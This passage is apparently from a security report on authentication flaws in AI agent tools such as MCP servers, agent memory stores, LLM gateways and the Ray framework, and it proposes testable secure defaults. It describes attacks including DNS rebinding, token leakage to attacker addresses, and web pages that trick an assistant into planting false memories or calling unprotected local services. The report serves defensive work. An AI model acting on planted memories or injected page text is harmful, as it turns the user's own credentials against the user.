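Some of the missing servers may still have been running. Between July 18 and July 21, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, although the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%. It is unlikely that more than 300 servers went online in three days. Padilla's scanner probably reached servers on July 21 that it had missed before, and it could have missed some again on July 24. The 41.6% also comes from a single three-day interval, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how fast MCP servers usually disappear.

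If many servers are this short-lived, attackers have less time to find them, but researchers also have less time to warn the owners. A server that disappears hasn't necessarily been fixed, and the same faulty code can reappear at a new address. Nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated most dangerous were gone after three days, which suggests that they last longer than the others, but the sample is small.

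Padilla also counted 687 tools that required no authentication and appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run shell commands. A few servers could account for many of these tools. Padilla sent nothing beyond harmless test commands.

Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers, who had 90 days to respond before publication. One was a SQL injection flaw in a document search server, which Padilla inferred from an unusually large response without reading or keeping the documents. Such tests show what an attacker could do, but neither Padilla nor Zhou and colleagues investigated whether attackers had already used these servers.

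Both scans relied on the "initialize" handshake, which MCP removed four days after Padilla's last scan. Future scans will also need to use its replacement, "server/discover", to find servers that support only the newest version.

### One authorization, many callers

A server can have valid authorization to use Slack and still not identify who is asking it to post a message. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this problem caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*.

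In the office example, the employee approves the connection to Slack once. The MCP server stores the token so that the employee doesn't have to approve the connection again each time the assistant posts a message. The next day, someone else who can reach the server sends it a request to post in the sales channel. The server posts the message using the stored token. Slack accepts the message because the token is genuine, and records it as authorized by the employee.

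Slack authorized the server to act for the employee, but the server failed to check whether the request came from the employee's assistant. It should have linked the stored token to the employee and required each caller to prove that it was acting for her. MCP's rules for HTTP make this possible, because a client must send its own token with every request, even within one session. Huang and colleagues blame the servers' developers, not the protocol, although MCP doesn't specify how a server should link a stored authorization to its callers.

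Two real projects, a Slack server and a server for Amazon's cloud billing data, logged in at startup with powerful credentials and used them for every later request. Anyone able to call the Slack server's tools could read and post messages.

### What the 46.4% includes

Huang and colleagues collected 6,137 open-source MCP server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, finds the code that runs when a client calls a tool. It follows each possible path from that code to sensitive operations, such as reading files or running commands, and looks for an authorization check along the way. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server in a test environment and calls the tool to see whether it runs.

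By this method, 2,846 projects (46.4%) handled authorization insecurely. The researchers sorted them into three groups, and some projects belong to more than one.

- **No check:** 1,279 projects ran tools for any caller.
- **One stored authorization:** 242 projects checked once, for example at startup, and reused the result for later calls.
- **Incomplete checks:** 1,639 projects checked while running, but relied on stored information or didn't apply the check consistently.

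The study's name for the problem best fits the second group, which is by far the smallest. Most of the 46.4% are projects with no check or an incomplete one. The percentage is also uncertain. The detailed results cover only about 5,400 of the 6,137 projects, and the 2,846 flagged projects are about 53% of those. In a test on 100 projects, MCPAuthChecker detected about nine in ten authorization checks. When it misses one, it can label a safe project as insecure.

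The researchers examined code, so their figure doesn't show how many insecure servers are online. The attack they describe requires a caller who can reach the server. A stdio server normally has only one caller, the agent that started it, and MCP advises such servers to take their credentials from the local environment, so failing to check each request does little harm. The same failure becomes dangerous if someone later exposes the server to a network, which takes a small connecting program and no change to the server's code.

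Popular projects did not do better. MCPAuthChecker rated about two thirds of the projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars as insecure, though there were only 66 of them. Huang and colleagues analyzed 87 widely used MCP-related projects and found that eight, or about one in eleven, had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. The two groups may not contain the same projects, but the difference suggests that far fewer projects have problems this severe than fail MCPAuthChecker's test.

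The researchers propose that a server create a separate session for each caller during the "initialize" step and attach the caller's identity and token to that session. MCP's July 2026 version removed both that step and the protocol's built-in sessions, so a server that follows the new version has to identify the caller from the token in each request.

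## What the failures have in common and where they differ

Counts of servers without a login cover only one way that authentication can fail. mcp-memory-service, LiteLLM and OpenClaw all checked credentials, but strangers could still get in. The table sorts the main cases into six classes. It includes Ray, a framework for distributed computing whose developers went years without adding a login.

| Class | Cases | Broken assumption | Test that would reveal it |
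|---|---|---|---|
| No check | mem0's self-hosted server before May 2026; OpenMemory; Bifrost's management API by default; Ray's job interface | Only trusted people can reach the server | Send a request without credentials from another machine |
| A check that misses some routes | mcp-memory-service's document routes | Developers add the check to every new route | Call every route without credentials |
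| A check that fails open | Nocturne Memory with an empty token; LiteLLM with no master key; LiteLLM's MCP endpoint | The settings are complete, and an error in the check does no harm | Remove each setting in turn, send a made-up token and disconnect the database |
| A check that reads the request differently from the router | LiteLLM's Host header flaw | The check and the router use the same path | Send malformed headers and compare the path that each part uses |
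| An identified caller allowed too much | mem0's configuration route; read-only tokens in mcp-memory-service; LiteLLM's key and user routes | Anyone with a valid key may use every function | Try every operation with the weakest valid key |
| A valid token sent to the wrong recipient | Apify's actor server; OpenClaw's control page; LangSmith Studio; Claude Code | The address belongs to the service that the token is for | Supply an address that the tester controls and see whether a token arrives |

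Developers can easily miss all six failures because they tend to test with an administrator's key, complete settings and the correct address. Each test in the table changes one of those conditions.

The early mem0 server is hard to classify because the sources disagree on whether it had no authentication check or one that failed open when no key was set. The difference matters for testing because, in the second case, a tester would find nothing wrong with a server that had a key. Two LiteLLM flaws, the JWT cache and the SQL injection, fit none of the classes because the check ran on the right request but was itself faulty.

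The example master key "sk-1234" doesn't fit either. A gateway that uses it checks every request correctly, but the key is public. In Wiz's count, the gateways with no master key failed open, but those that still had the example key would have passed every test in the table. A tester has to try the published key to find these gateways.

### What recurs

Many of these tools began as software for one trusted person. OpenMemory and OpenClaw normally run on the user's own computer, where a password seems to add little. The risk changes when someone moves the program to a shared machine or publishes a container's port. Neither step requires changing the code, so a developer who reviewed it for local use would have had no reason to look at it again. LiteLLM is a partial exception because companies use it as a shared gateway, but its open mode without a master key also suited a developer working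 alone.

Developers also added second interfaces alongside protected ones. mcp-memory-service enforced read-only tokens on its ordinary routes but not on its MCP endpoint, and LiteLLM wrote separate authentication code for its own MCP endpoint. MCP makes this mistake easier to make, because every tool call arrives at one path and developers can't simply copy the checks from an ordinary web interface.

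Ray has a similar gap, but between HTTP methods instead of interfaces. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Ray package*, its dashboard blocked POST and PUT requests from web pages but not DELETE requests. A malicious page could therefore delete jobs or shut down Serve, the part of Ray that runs models for other programs.

Broad, long-lived credentials make the consequences of these flaws worse, though they don't cause any of them. OpenClaw's gateway token and Apify's default API token were both broad, and they stayed useful to a thief for much longer than LangSmith's five-minute tokens. Credentials are broad partly because nobody knows in advance which tools an agent will need.

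### Who has to act, and what an upgrade leaves behind

The cases differ in how an attack starts and in what the owner has to do afterwards.

| Case | Who has to act besides the attacker | Does the attacker need to reach the server? | What to do after upgrading, if an attack may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open memory stores | Usually nobody | Yes, directly or sometimes through the user's browser | Look for planted memories and replace any provider keys stored there |
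| LiteLLM and Bifrost | Nobody | Yes, and some flaws also require an ordinary key | Replace the gateway's keys and the credentials it holds, and look for new accounts or programs |
| Apify's actor server | The user or agent inspects or runs a malicious Actor | No | Replace the API token |
| OpenClaw's control page | The user opens a link or a malicious website | No, because the user's browser can make the connection | Replace the gateway token and check the settings and scheduled jobs |
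| Claude Code | The user opens a malicious project | No | Replace the API key |

Internet scans can find only servers that accept connections from the internet, so they provide little evidence about the last three rows. An owner with a firewall around everything could still have lost a token to a malicious Actor or link.

An upgrade is enough only if nobody exploited the flaw first, and owners often can't tell whether anyone did. mem0's early server had no request log, and a token stolen through Apify's actor server never passed through Apify's platform. Replacing a key is a small burden compared with the risk of leaving a stolen one in use. A planted memory is harder to deal with, because replacing keys doesn't remove it and it can look like any other memory.

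### Are these ordinary web flaws?

One could argue that none of this has much to do with agents. The CWE list has entries for nearly all of it:

- CWE-306 covers a missing authentication check.
- CWE-288 covers a way around authentication through another path or channel.
- CWE-636 covers failing open.
- CWE-436 covers two parts of a system that interpret the same input differently.
- CWE-862 covers missing authorization.

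Tokens sent to the wrong recipient fit less neatly, and NVD filed the Apify leak under server-side request forgery.

Attackers exploit the same mistakes in software unrelated to agents. In June, CISA (2026) added a missing authentication check in Splunk Enterprise, a program for searching logs, to its KEV catalog. A year earlier, CISA (2025) had added an unprotected alternate channel in CrushFTP, a file-transfer server. SANS, a security training organization, lists another exploited flaw that let attackers bypass the login through an alternate path, this one in N-able N-central, which IT companies use to manage customers' computers.

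Even mem0's use of a name as proof of identity closely resembles a case in GCVE's *CWE-306*, in which a service for Eilik robots gave anyone a valid device token for any serial number. A serial number identifies a robot as a user_id identifies a person, and neither is secret.

The argument is therefore right about causes. A tester who knew nothing about language models could have run almost every test in the first table. The argument is less useful for judging the harm, because agents add stored instructions, tools that can take actions, and pooled credentials.

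Instructions stored in an agent's memory resemble stored cross-site scripting, an old web attack in which an attacker saves a script in a comment and it runs in the browser of everyone who later reads the page. Web developers can reliably prevent this by encoding the comment so that the browser displays the script as text. Nobody has an equally reliable way to make a model treat a memory only as information. This difference is the strongest argument that the agent failures involve something new, but there is no recorded case of an agent acting on a memory planted through these flaws, so how much the difference matters in practice is still unknown.

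Tools that can take actions are less new, since someone who breaks into N-central can also run commands on other people's computers. A model's ability to take the step in an attack that once required a person, such as choosing a malicious Actor, is newer.

Pooled credentials have the most precedents. Password managers and the servers that build and publish software also hold keys to many other systems. An LLM gateway differs in what people expect it to hold. Shriki notes that people usually worry that a stranger will use an open gateway to run up the model bill. Shriki tested whether an intruder could get further and found that one could reach the machine and the wider cloud environment. An owner who thinks of LiteLLM as a billing tool will probably protect it less carefully than a password manager, even though an intruder could gain as much from it.

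The CVSS base score does not fully reflect these additions, as the low score for creating false memories in mem0 showed.

### The "trusted network" defense and Ray

Developers often respond to reports of a missing login by saying they never meant the tool to be exposed to the internet. Ray's developers have relied on this defense for longer than those of any of the agent tools. Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across a cluster of machines, and companies use it to train and run AI models. Its job interface accepts commands over the network and runs them on the cluster.

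The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported that Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 had no authentication, a flaw later assigned CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed two other flaws from the same report in version 2.8.1 but did not fix this one.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why Ray had no built-in login. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can send requests to the dashboard is already supposed to be able to run code, and a flaw in the dashboard gives them no extra power. The security boundary lies outside the cluster, and the operator has to keep untrusted machines out. Anyscale did not consider the missing login a vulnerability, "or even a bug". It also feared that a built-in login would create a "facade of security" that users would rely on instead of isolating their clusters properly. Still, it accepted that reasonable people could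 disagree and promised to add authentication in a future release.

The argument about extra power is sound for a person inside the boundary, but it depends on the operator having set one up. The worry about a facade is a prediction about how people behave. It may be correct, but many operators had neither a login nor an isolated network.

By March 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo had found attackers using the open job interface. The attackers had compromised thousands of servers, according to Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024). Many of the machines still had their command history, which could contain secrets and helped the attackers understand what they had found.

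In its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale called these clusters "misconfigured" and released a tool that checks for open ports. The tool can miss a cluster if a firewall forwards a different outside port to Ray, and it can't tell whether an open port requires a login.

The dispute made the flaw harder to manage. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* is labelled "Disputed" and records Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray isn't intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. Oligo's researchers warned in 2024 that a disputed flaw doesn't appear in static scans, which compare installed software with lists of known vulnerabilities. They later wrote that operators could detect the Ray flaw but had no fixed version to install. Either way, a company that relied on routine upgrades would have stayed vulnerable.

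*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second wave of attacks, in which attackers submitted a job to an open cluster and then used Ray's own scheduler to run their code on every machine in it. They didn't need to break anything, because Ray was designed to work this way. The attackers mined cryptocurrency, using only about 60% of the processors to avoid notice, and searched for Amazon cloud credentials. They kept one remote connection open for 22 hours.

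Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand when they first looked. The figure is uncertain, because some of the servers are honeypots and because they also describe the growth as tenfold, which doesn't fit those numbers. But even a much smaller count would show that many operators ignored the warning to keep Ray on a controlled network.

### Tokens for Ray, two years later

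Anyscale kept its promise in November 2025 with Ray 2.52.0, which could require a shared token on every request. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) conceded that relying on the network was "not ideal" for shared or cloud-hosted clusters. The announcement described the feature as "opt-out", but operators had to turn it on.

VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats that default as a vulnerability in its own right, with a score of 9.3. VulnCheck registered it as CVE-2025-34351 on November 26 but had withdrawn it by December 2 at the request of MITRE, which helps run the CVE program. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two reasons: the record conflicted with the 2023 record, and the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. By that reasoning, a vendor can keep missing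 authentication off the CVE list by stating in advance that protection is left to the network. LiteLLM's security policy similarly excludes attacks on gateways with no master key.

On the day VulnCheck registered its record, another flaw became public that weakened the defense more. GitHub's *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025) describes CVE-2025-62593, which lets a website submit jobs to Ray through a developer's browser. Ray tried to reject browsers by looking for "Mozilla" at the start of the User-Agent header, which identifies the program making the request, but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change this header. By combining this with DNS rebinding, a malicious page or advertisement could run commands on the developer's computer. The page could also attack Ray clusters elsewhere on a private company network.

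A developer who followed Anyscale's advice and kept Ray off the internet could still have been attacked through a malicious web page opened in a browser on the private network. Requiring a token would have stopped the page from submitting a job to Ray, because the page wouldn't have had the token. Ray 2.52.0 fixes this flaw even with tokens turned off.

According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, CISA added the browser flaw to its KEV catalog on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies until August 20 to upgrade or stop using Ray. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) lists a score of 9.4. Public evidence about the attacks is more limited than the short deadline suggests. Corgea's *CVE-2025-62593 Ray dashboard DNS rebinding RCE* reports that one botnet's attempt still had "Mozilla" in the header, so Ray's original check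 would have rejected it. CISA's listing confirms that exploitation happened, but not how often the attacks worked or whether they came through a browser.

Ray has since been changing its defaults in stages. According to the documentation for the current release, version 2.59 requires a token by default when a Python program starts a new local cluster. If an operator starts a cluster from the command line and no token exists, Ray logs a warning and runs without authentication, so it still fails open. In version 2.61, according to Ray's development documentation, the same command without a token stops with an error, and every cluster needs a token unless the operator turns authentication off.

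### How far the defense holds

Anyscale was right that a token can't replace network isolation. All users and machines in a Ray cluster share one token, which never expires and crosses the network unencrypted if the operator uses plain HTTP. Anyone who obtains it can run any code on the cluster. Ray's *Security* still tells operators to enforce isolation outside the cluster and treats tokens as an additional layer.

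The defense is also more convincing when somebody builds the trusted network. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a version of its OpenShift AI platform that automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster, so protection doesn't depend on operators having read a warning in the manual.

Among agent tools, the defense that a trusted network makes authentication unnecessary works best for a stdio MCP server, which has no network address. OpenClaw normally listens only on the user's machine, but the malicious link still worked because the browser connected the attacker to the local server, as it did with Ray. The defense is weaker for Nocturne Memory, whose default settings exposed it to the network while its instructions told local users to leave the token empty. It doesn't apply to LiteLLM when a whole company uses one gateway, because an employee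 with an ordinary key is inside the trusted network but still shouldn't be able to read the provider keys.

Agents give outsiders another way into a private network. An assistant that reads web pages takes in outside text while it has access to internal services. If text on a page leads it to call an unprotected local service, the request comes from a trusted machine.

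## What secure defaults for agent tools would require

If a private network can't keep out strangers' requests, the server has to refuse them itself from its first run. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP software, traces most of the missing authentication it found to three kinds of setting: listening on every network interface, accepting every web origin and turning authentication off. Templates and frameworks for new servers make these the easiest choices. The study therefore recommends changing the frameworks' defaults as the way to reduce risk across all MCP software that takes the least effort.

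### A specification that can be tested

The table lists nine requirements and the failure each one prevents. A tester can check nearly all of them from outside, without reading the code.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The server generates its own random credential at first start | Published default keys, and checks that do nothing when no key is set | LiteLLM's "sk-1234" |
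| It refuses to listen beyond its own machine without authentication | No check | Nocturne Memory, Bifrost in Docker |
| Every route requires a credential unless a developer has declared it public | A check that misses some routes | mcp-memory-service's document routes |
| Missing settings, misspelled values and errors end in refusal | A check that fails open | LiteLLM's MCP endpoint |
| The check and the router use the same path | A check that reads the request differently from the router | LiteLLM's Host header flaw |
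| The server rejects unknown Host and Origin headers | Websites that reach a local server through the user's browser | Ray, OpenClaw |
| Reading, writing and administration need separate permissions | An identified caller allowed too much | mem0's configuration route |
| A client attaches a credential only after verifying the final host | A valid token sent to the wrong recipient | Apify's actor server |
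| A token works at one service and, if possible, for one client | Misuse of a token that has already leaked | Any stolen bearer token |

A generated credential has to persist across restarts. Cognee, another open-source memory store, creates a random signing secret for each process if the operator hasn't set one, so no two installations share a secret. But its users have to log in again after every restart, and if two copies of the server run side by side, each rejects the other's tokens. Saving the secret to a file at first start would solve the restart problem, though in a container the file has to be in storage that outlasts the container.

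A program inside a container can't tell whether the operator has published its port, so it should require authentication when it listens on any address except loopback.

The way a server handles misspelled settings can determine whether it fails open or closed. One Cognee setting controls whether the server may fetch web addresses for its callers. In version 1.6.7 and earlier, only "false", "0", "no" and "off" turned fetching off, so an operator who typed "flase" left it on. From version 1.6.8, an operator who types "ture" turns it off. Another setting controls login cookies, and the server doesn't start unless its value is "true" or "false". Refusing to start is the better design for security settings because the operator finds out about the mistake immediately.

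Permissions on a server's routes don't limit what the server can do to the machine it runs on. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) propose that each MCP server declare which files, networks and secrets it needs, and that a separate program block access to everything else. They generated these declarations automatically for popular servers and sent 96 to the developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes, so somebody still has to review and correct them. The blocking added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. The method can't stop a server from misusing access that it legitimately needs.

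### Checking Host and Origin

In a DNS rebinding attack, the Host header contains the attacker's domain name. A local server can block the attack by rejecting any request whose Host header doesn't name "localhost" or "127.0.0.1". It can also check the Origin header to reject ordinary requests from other websites.

Developers of several MCP libraries added these checks only in 2026. According to Mondoo, the Rust library has accepted only loopback names by default since version 1.4.0, released on April 9. DevGuard's *GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m* (2026) describes a Ruby library that checked neither header before version 0.23.0, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026) covers a Go library that didn't check Host before 0.56.0. OSV reports that two ways of connecting in the Python library could check both headers, but a third, based on WebSockets, checked neither. Few servers were affected, because a developer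 had to add the WebSocket connection deliberately.

An operator who moves a server from a laptop to a shared machine has to add its new name to the allowed list, or legitimate requests will fail. The checks don't replace a login, because programs other than browsers can forge both headers.

### Tying a credential to its destination

A program can store each credential with the host it belongs to and send it only to that host. If an administrator changes the model provider's address in an LLM gateway, the gateway should require a new key instead of sending the old one to the new address. This would have stopped attackers from collecting provider keys by redirecting LiteLLM's requests.

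Model Context Protocol has a similar rule for the credentials that identify a client to an authorization server. The client must store them under that server's identifier and register again if the server changes.

Redirects need the same care. Cognee's connectors for services such as Slack and GitHub don't follow them. If a service replies with a redirect, the request fails, so the connector doesn't send the credential to another host.

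### Audience restriction, step by step

Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig (2020), in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, also known as RFC 8707, define how a client tells an authorization server where it plans to use a token. In the office example, the process works like this:

1. The assistant asks for a token and puts the MCP server's address in a field named "resource".
2. The authorization server checks whether it can issue tokens for that address. If not, it returns the error "invalid_target".
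3. The authorization server issues a token that names the MCP server as its audience. In a JWT, the name goes in a field called "aud".
4. The assistant sends the token to the MCP server.
5. The MCP server looks for its own name in the token and rejects the request if it finds a different one.

If the MCP server's operator turns malicious, they can't use the employee's token at the accounting service, because that service also accepts only tokens that name it as the recipient.

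The protection depends on all three parties. RFC 8707 only recommends that the authorization server restrict the token, so a client can ask for a restricted token and receive one that works more widely. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026), a draft from March 2026, proposes that the authorization server report which resource the token is for, so that the client can check. If a token names several audiences, any of those services can use it at the others. If several customers share one host, the address has to identify the customer, or one customer's token may work on another's data.

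### Proof of possession, step by step

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes how to tie a token to a secret key that the client never sends, so a thief can't use a stolen token without the key.

1. The client creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and shares the public key, which lets others check them.
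2. When it asks for a token, it attaches a signed proof. The proof contains the public key, the request's method and address, the time and a unique ID.
3. The authorization server issues a token tied to that public key.
4. For every later request, the client signs a new proof, which also contains a hash of the token.
5. The receiving server checks the signature and the time. It also checks that the key matches the token and that the method and address match the request. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

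If Apify's API had required such proofs when the actor server sent a user's token to a stranger, the stranger would have received the token with a proof signed for the stranger's own address. Apify would have rejected that proof, and the stranger couldn't have made another without the private key.

The proof doesn't cover the body of a request. MCP clients send every tool call to the same path with the same method, so an attacker who captured a token and a fresh proof could attach them to a call for a different tool. The server can prevent this by accepting each proof only once, but that is difficult if several machines share the work without sharing a record of used proofs. The server can also require each proof to contain a value the server recently issued, which stops an attacker from preparing proofs in advance.

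### Which thefts each method stops

| Theft | Audience restriction | DPoP |
|---|---|---|
| A service uses a token it received at another service | Stops it | Stops it |
| A client sends a token to the wrong host, and the thief uses it at the right one | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| A thief copies a token from a log | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| A thief captures a token and its proof, then repeats the request at the same address | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the server rejects used proofs |
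| Malicious code runs inside the client | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it, because the code can have new proofs signed |
| An attacker starts a login and receives the victim's authorization code | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it, because the attacker ties the token to their own key |
| An intruder takes over a gateway that holds both tokens and private keys | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

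DPoP covers more of the 2026 thefts, and Fett and colleagues consider it more practical because audience restriction has proved too cumbersome for many organizations. But the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires audience restriction, doesn't include DPoP among the standards for its authorization rules, and has clients send ordinary bearer tokens.

Neither method would help with a provider key or a LiteLLM master key, which are plain secrets issued without OAuth. A small team running one memory store would gain more from a generated key and a fixed list of destinations than from setting up an authorization server.

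### A memory store from installation to first shared use

Suppose the firm with the office assistant installs a new memory store that meets the specification. When it first starts, the store generates an administrator's key and a signing secret and saves them in a file that only the store's account can read. It listens on 127.0.0.1, which the assistant can reach because it runs on the same machine. A setup command creates a separate key for the assistant and writes it into the assistant's settings, so the employee doesn't have to copy anything by hand.

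The store then needs its first administrator account. Mem0's server gives this account to whoever registers first, and Mem0's *REST API Server* lists an open route that reports whether setup is still needed. A stranger could use that route to look for unclaimed servers. The content management system Joomla has a similar problem, so it requires some people installing it to delete a file with a random name, which proves that they control the machine. The firm's store requires a code from its settings file for the same reason.

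A month later, the sales team wants to share the store, so the operator changes the listening address to make it reachable from the office network. Before starting, the store checks that authentication is on, that the operator has listed the hostname colleagues will use to reach it, and that connections will be encrypted. The operator forgot to list the hostname, so the store doesn't start and reports the missing setting.

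The operator adds the name and creates the keys. One key lets the assistant read and write memories for everyone on the team. The other lets a trainee's script only read the trainee's own memories. Neither key works on the administrator's routes.

The store should pass these tests before anyone else uses it.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Connect from another machine before sharing is on | No connection |
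| Turn authentication off and start the store on the office network | The store refuses to start |
| Call every route without a key, using a list produced by the program itself | 401, except on routes declared public |
| Send an empty key, a made-up key and every example key in the manual | 401 each time |
| Stop the database and send a made-up key | An error and no data |
| Send a valid key with an unknown website in Origin, then with an unknown name in Host | 403 both times |
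| Try to save and delete memories with the trainee's key, through the ordinary routes and through MCP | 403 each time |
| Ask for Alice's memories with the trainee's key | 403 |
| Change the model provider's address | The store asks for a new provider key |
| Redirect the store's request from a test provider to another host | No key reaches the other host |
| Restart the store, then upgrade it | Existing keys work and the earlier tests still pass |

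Developers can run most of these tests automatically before each release. The list of routes has to come from the program, because a hand-written list could leave out a new route that the developers also forgot to protect.

A memory store that passes an authentication test can still hold a false memory, because an attacker can use a web page to trick the assistant into saving one with the assistant's own valid key.

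### A startup report and a plain warning

At startup, Cognee prints a line beginning "auth posture" that shows whether the server requires authentication and why. The reason may be the default, a setting the operator chose, or a rule that overrode the setting. If an operator sets REQUIRE_AUTHENTICATION to "false" but leaves on the mode that keeps users' data separate, Cognee keeps authentication on and reports that the mode forced it.

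Some tools log a warning only when a setting is unsafe. mem0 does this if the operator has turned authentication off. Rapid7 describes a similar choice in the fix for CVE-2026-11624, a flaw in MCP software that didn't check which host a request named. The developers added a list of allowed hosts but made it accept every host by default so that existing installations would keep working. The program warns about this each time it starts.

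The report is more useful than the warning because it also appears when the server is secure. A missing warning could mean that the server is secure or that the check never ran. An operator's deployment script can look for Cognee's line and stop if it is missing or shows that authentication is off.

But the line shows only whether the server requires a login. Cognee's Docker Compose file creates an administrator account with the password "default_password" unless the operator chooses another. The line can then correctly show that authentication is on even though anyone who has read the manual can log in. A better line would also flag published passwords, the listening address and the public routes.

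When a tool on a network has no authentication, refusing to start is safer than issuing a report or a warning. Neither of those blocks requests, and many people never read the logs of a program that works.

### What stricter defaults cost

Upgrades cause the most immediate trouble. When mem0 made login the default, its agents lost access to their memories, and the developers of mcp-memory-service turned OAuth off again after a missing key stopped servers from starting. Even small improvements can disrupt users. When Cognee began canceling login sessions after a password change, every user had to sign in again. Turning on hashing for stored API keys on a running Cognee server disables all existing keys until someone converts or replaces them.

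These failures are at least visible, and an operator can usually fix them in an afternoon, whereas an open server appears to work normally while a stranger copies its data. But operators may stay on an old version with known flaws if an upgrade breaks too much. Developers can reduce that risk by generating the missing key during the upgrade and printing the exact change each client needs.

Developers can also give notice before removing a feature, as MCP does by keeping deprecated features for at least twelve months. That is reasonable for outdated features but too long for an unauthenticated admin route, which attackers can use in the meantime.

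For local development, the main drawback is an extra key to manage. A setup command can write it into the settings of programs on the same machine, as in the example. Without that step, a project can fall back on a built-in password. Cognee removed its built-in password from the server itself but put it back in the Docker Compose file so that the login page would work immediately.

Some users will still turn off authentication. Developers of open-source software can't prevent this, but they can allow it only when the server listens on a loopback address, so that a setting chosen for a laptop doesn't take effect on a shared server. They can also make the setting expire at the next restart. Host and Origin checks should stay on even when authentication is off, because web pages open in the laptop's browser can still send requests to the server.

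### Whether defaults change exposure

Three widely used databases adopted stricter defaults after operators left many installations open. Redis 3.2 (2016) began refusing connections from other machines if the operator had set neither a password nor a listening address. MongoDB 3.6 (2017) listened only on the local machine by default. Elasticsearch 8.0 (2022) turned on authentication and generated an administrator's password at first start. These changes closely match the first two requirements in the specification.

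Counting open databases before and after each release wouldn't show how much the new default helped. In the same years, attackers were wiping open databases and demanding ransoms, which gave operators another reason to secure them, and cloud companies were changing their firewall settings. Old installations also kept their old defaults, and the count could rise because more people were using the database.

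*No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch et al., 2022) provides more direct evidence from other software. It examined 25 popular programs with administrative functions, such as tools for building software and managing clusters. Nine had no authentication in their default configuration or left their setup page open to anyone. Four more had been insecure in older versions, and five were easy to misconfigure. A scan of the internet found 4,221 open installations of these 18 programs, and more than half were still open four weeks later.

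The researchers also put all 18 programs online as decoys. Within four weeks they recorded 2,195 attacks, which compromised seven of the programs, some within hours. They conclude that programs with secure defaults are considerably less likely to be compromised.

The decoys are good evidence that attackers find and use open installations. The correlation between defaults and exposure may not be causal, because programs with secure defaults may also have more careful developers or more experienced users. Comparing versions of one program is a fairer test, although people who upgrade may also be more careful in other ways. Jupyter Notebook, for example, began generating a random password in version 4.3, and Karl and colleagues identified installations' versions so that they could infer the defaults.

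There is still a good reason to expect defaults to have a causal effect. If a server listens only on its own machine, a stranger on the internet can't connect to it directly, even if its owner takes no other precautions. It is uncertain how many owners will change the setting to make something work. A study could measure this by randomly assigning different defaults to new users and checking their servers a month later.

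Karl and colleagues left out published default passwords because they couldn't test them ethically, so their results say little about keys such as "sk-1234".

### Official guidance and law

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires every HTTP server to check the Origin header, which identifies the site behind a browser request, but only recommends authentication and, for local servers, listening on a loopback address. Servers that accept tokens face stricter requirements, including checking that each token was issued for them. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also recommends short-lived tokens to limit how long a leaked one can be used. The current version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, keeps these rules from earlier versions. They determine compliance with the protocol but have no legal force.

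Guidance from public agencies is broader and older. In 2023, CISA and agencies from allied countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. It recommends that software makers eliminate default passwords and put security ahead of compatibility with old versions. It also recommends replacing "hardening guides", which explain how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing a safe default. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022) likewise recommends that developers choose secure default settings. Both documents are voluntary.

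OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for developers, included failing open in the 2025 edition of its *Top 10* list of web application risks. The list isn't binding, although customers can write it into contracts.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these texts that is law. It requires products with digital elements to have a secure default configuration and to protect against unauthorized access, for example through authentication. The Act entered into force on December 10, 2024. As adopted, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, but its main requirements don't apply until December 11, 2027. A product already on the market by then is largely exempt from the main requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it.

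The Act doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a volunteer's memory store may fall outside it. A company that sells a product built on an open-source gateway is more likely to be covered. The Act requires manufacturers to choose measures that fit the product's risks, but it doesn't prescribe a particular design such as a generated key or a loopback address. An agent tool that holds other services' credentials would be hard to describe as low-risk.
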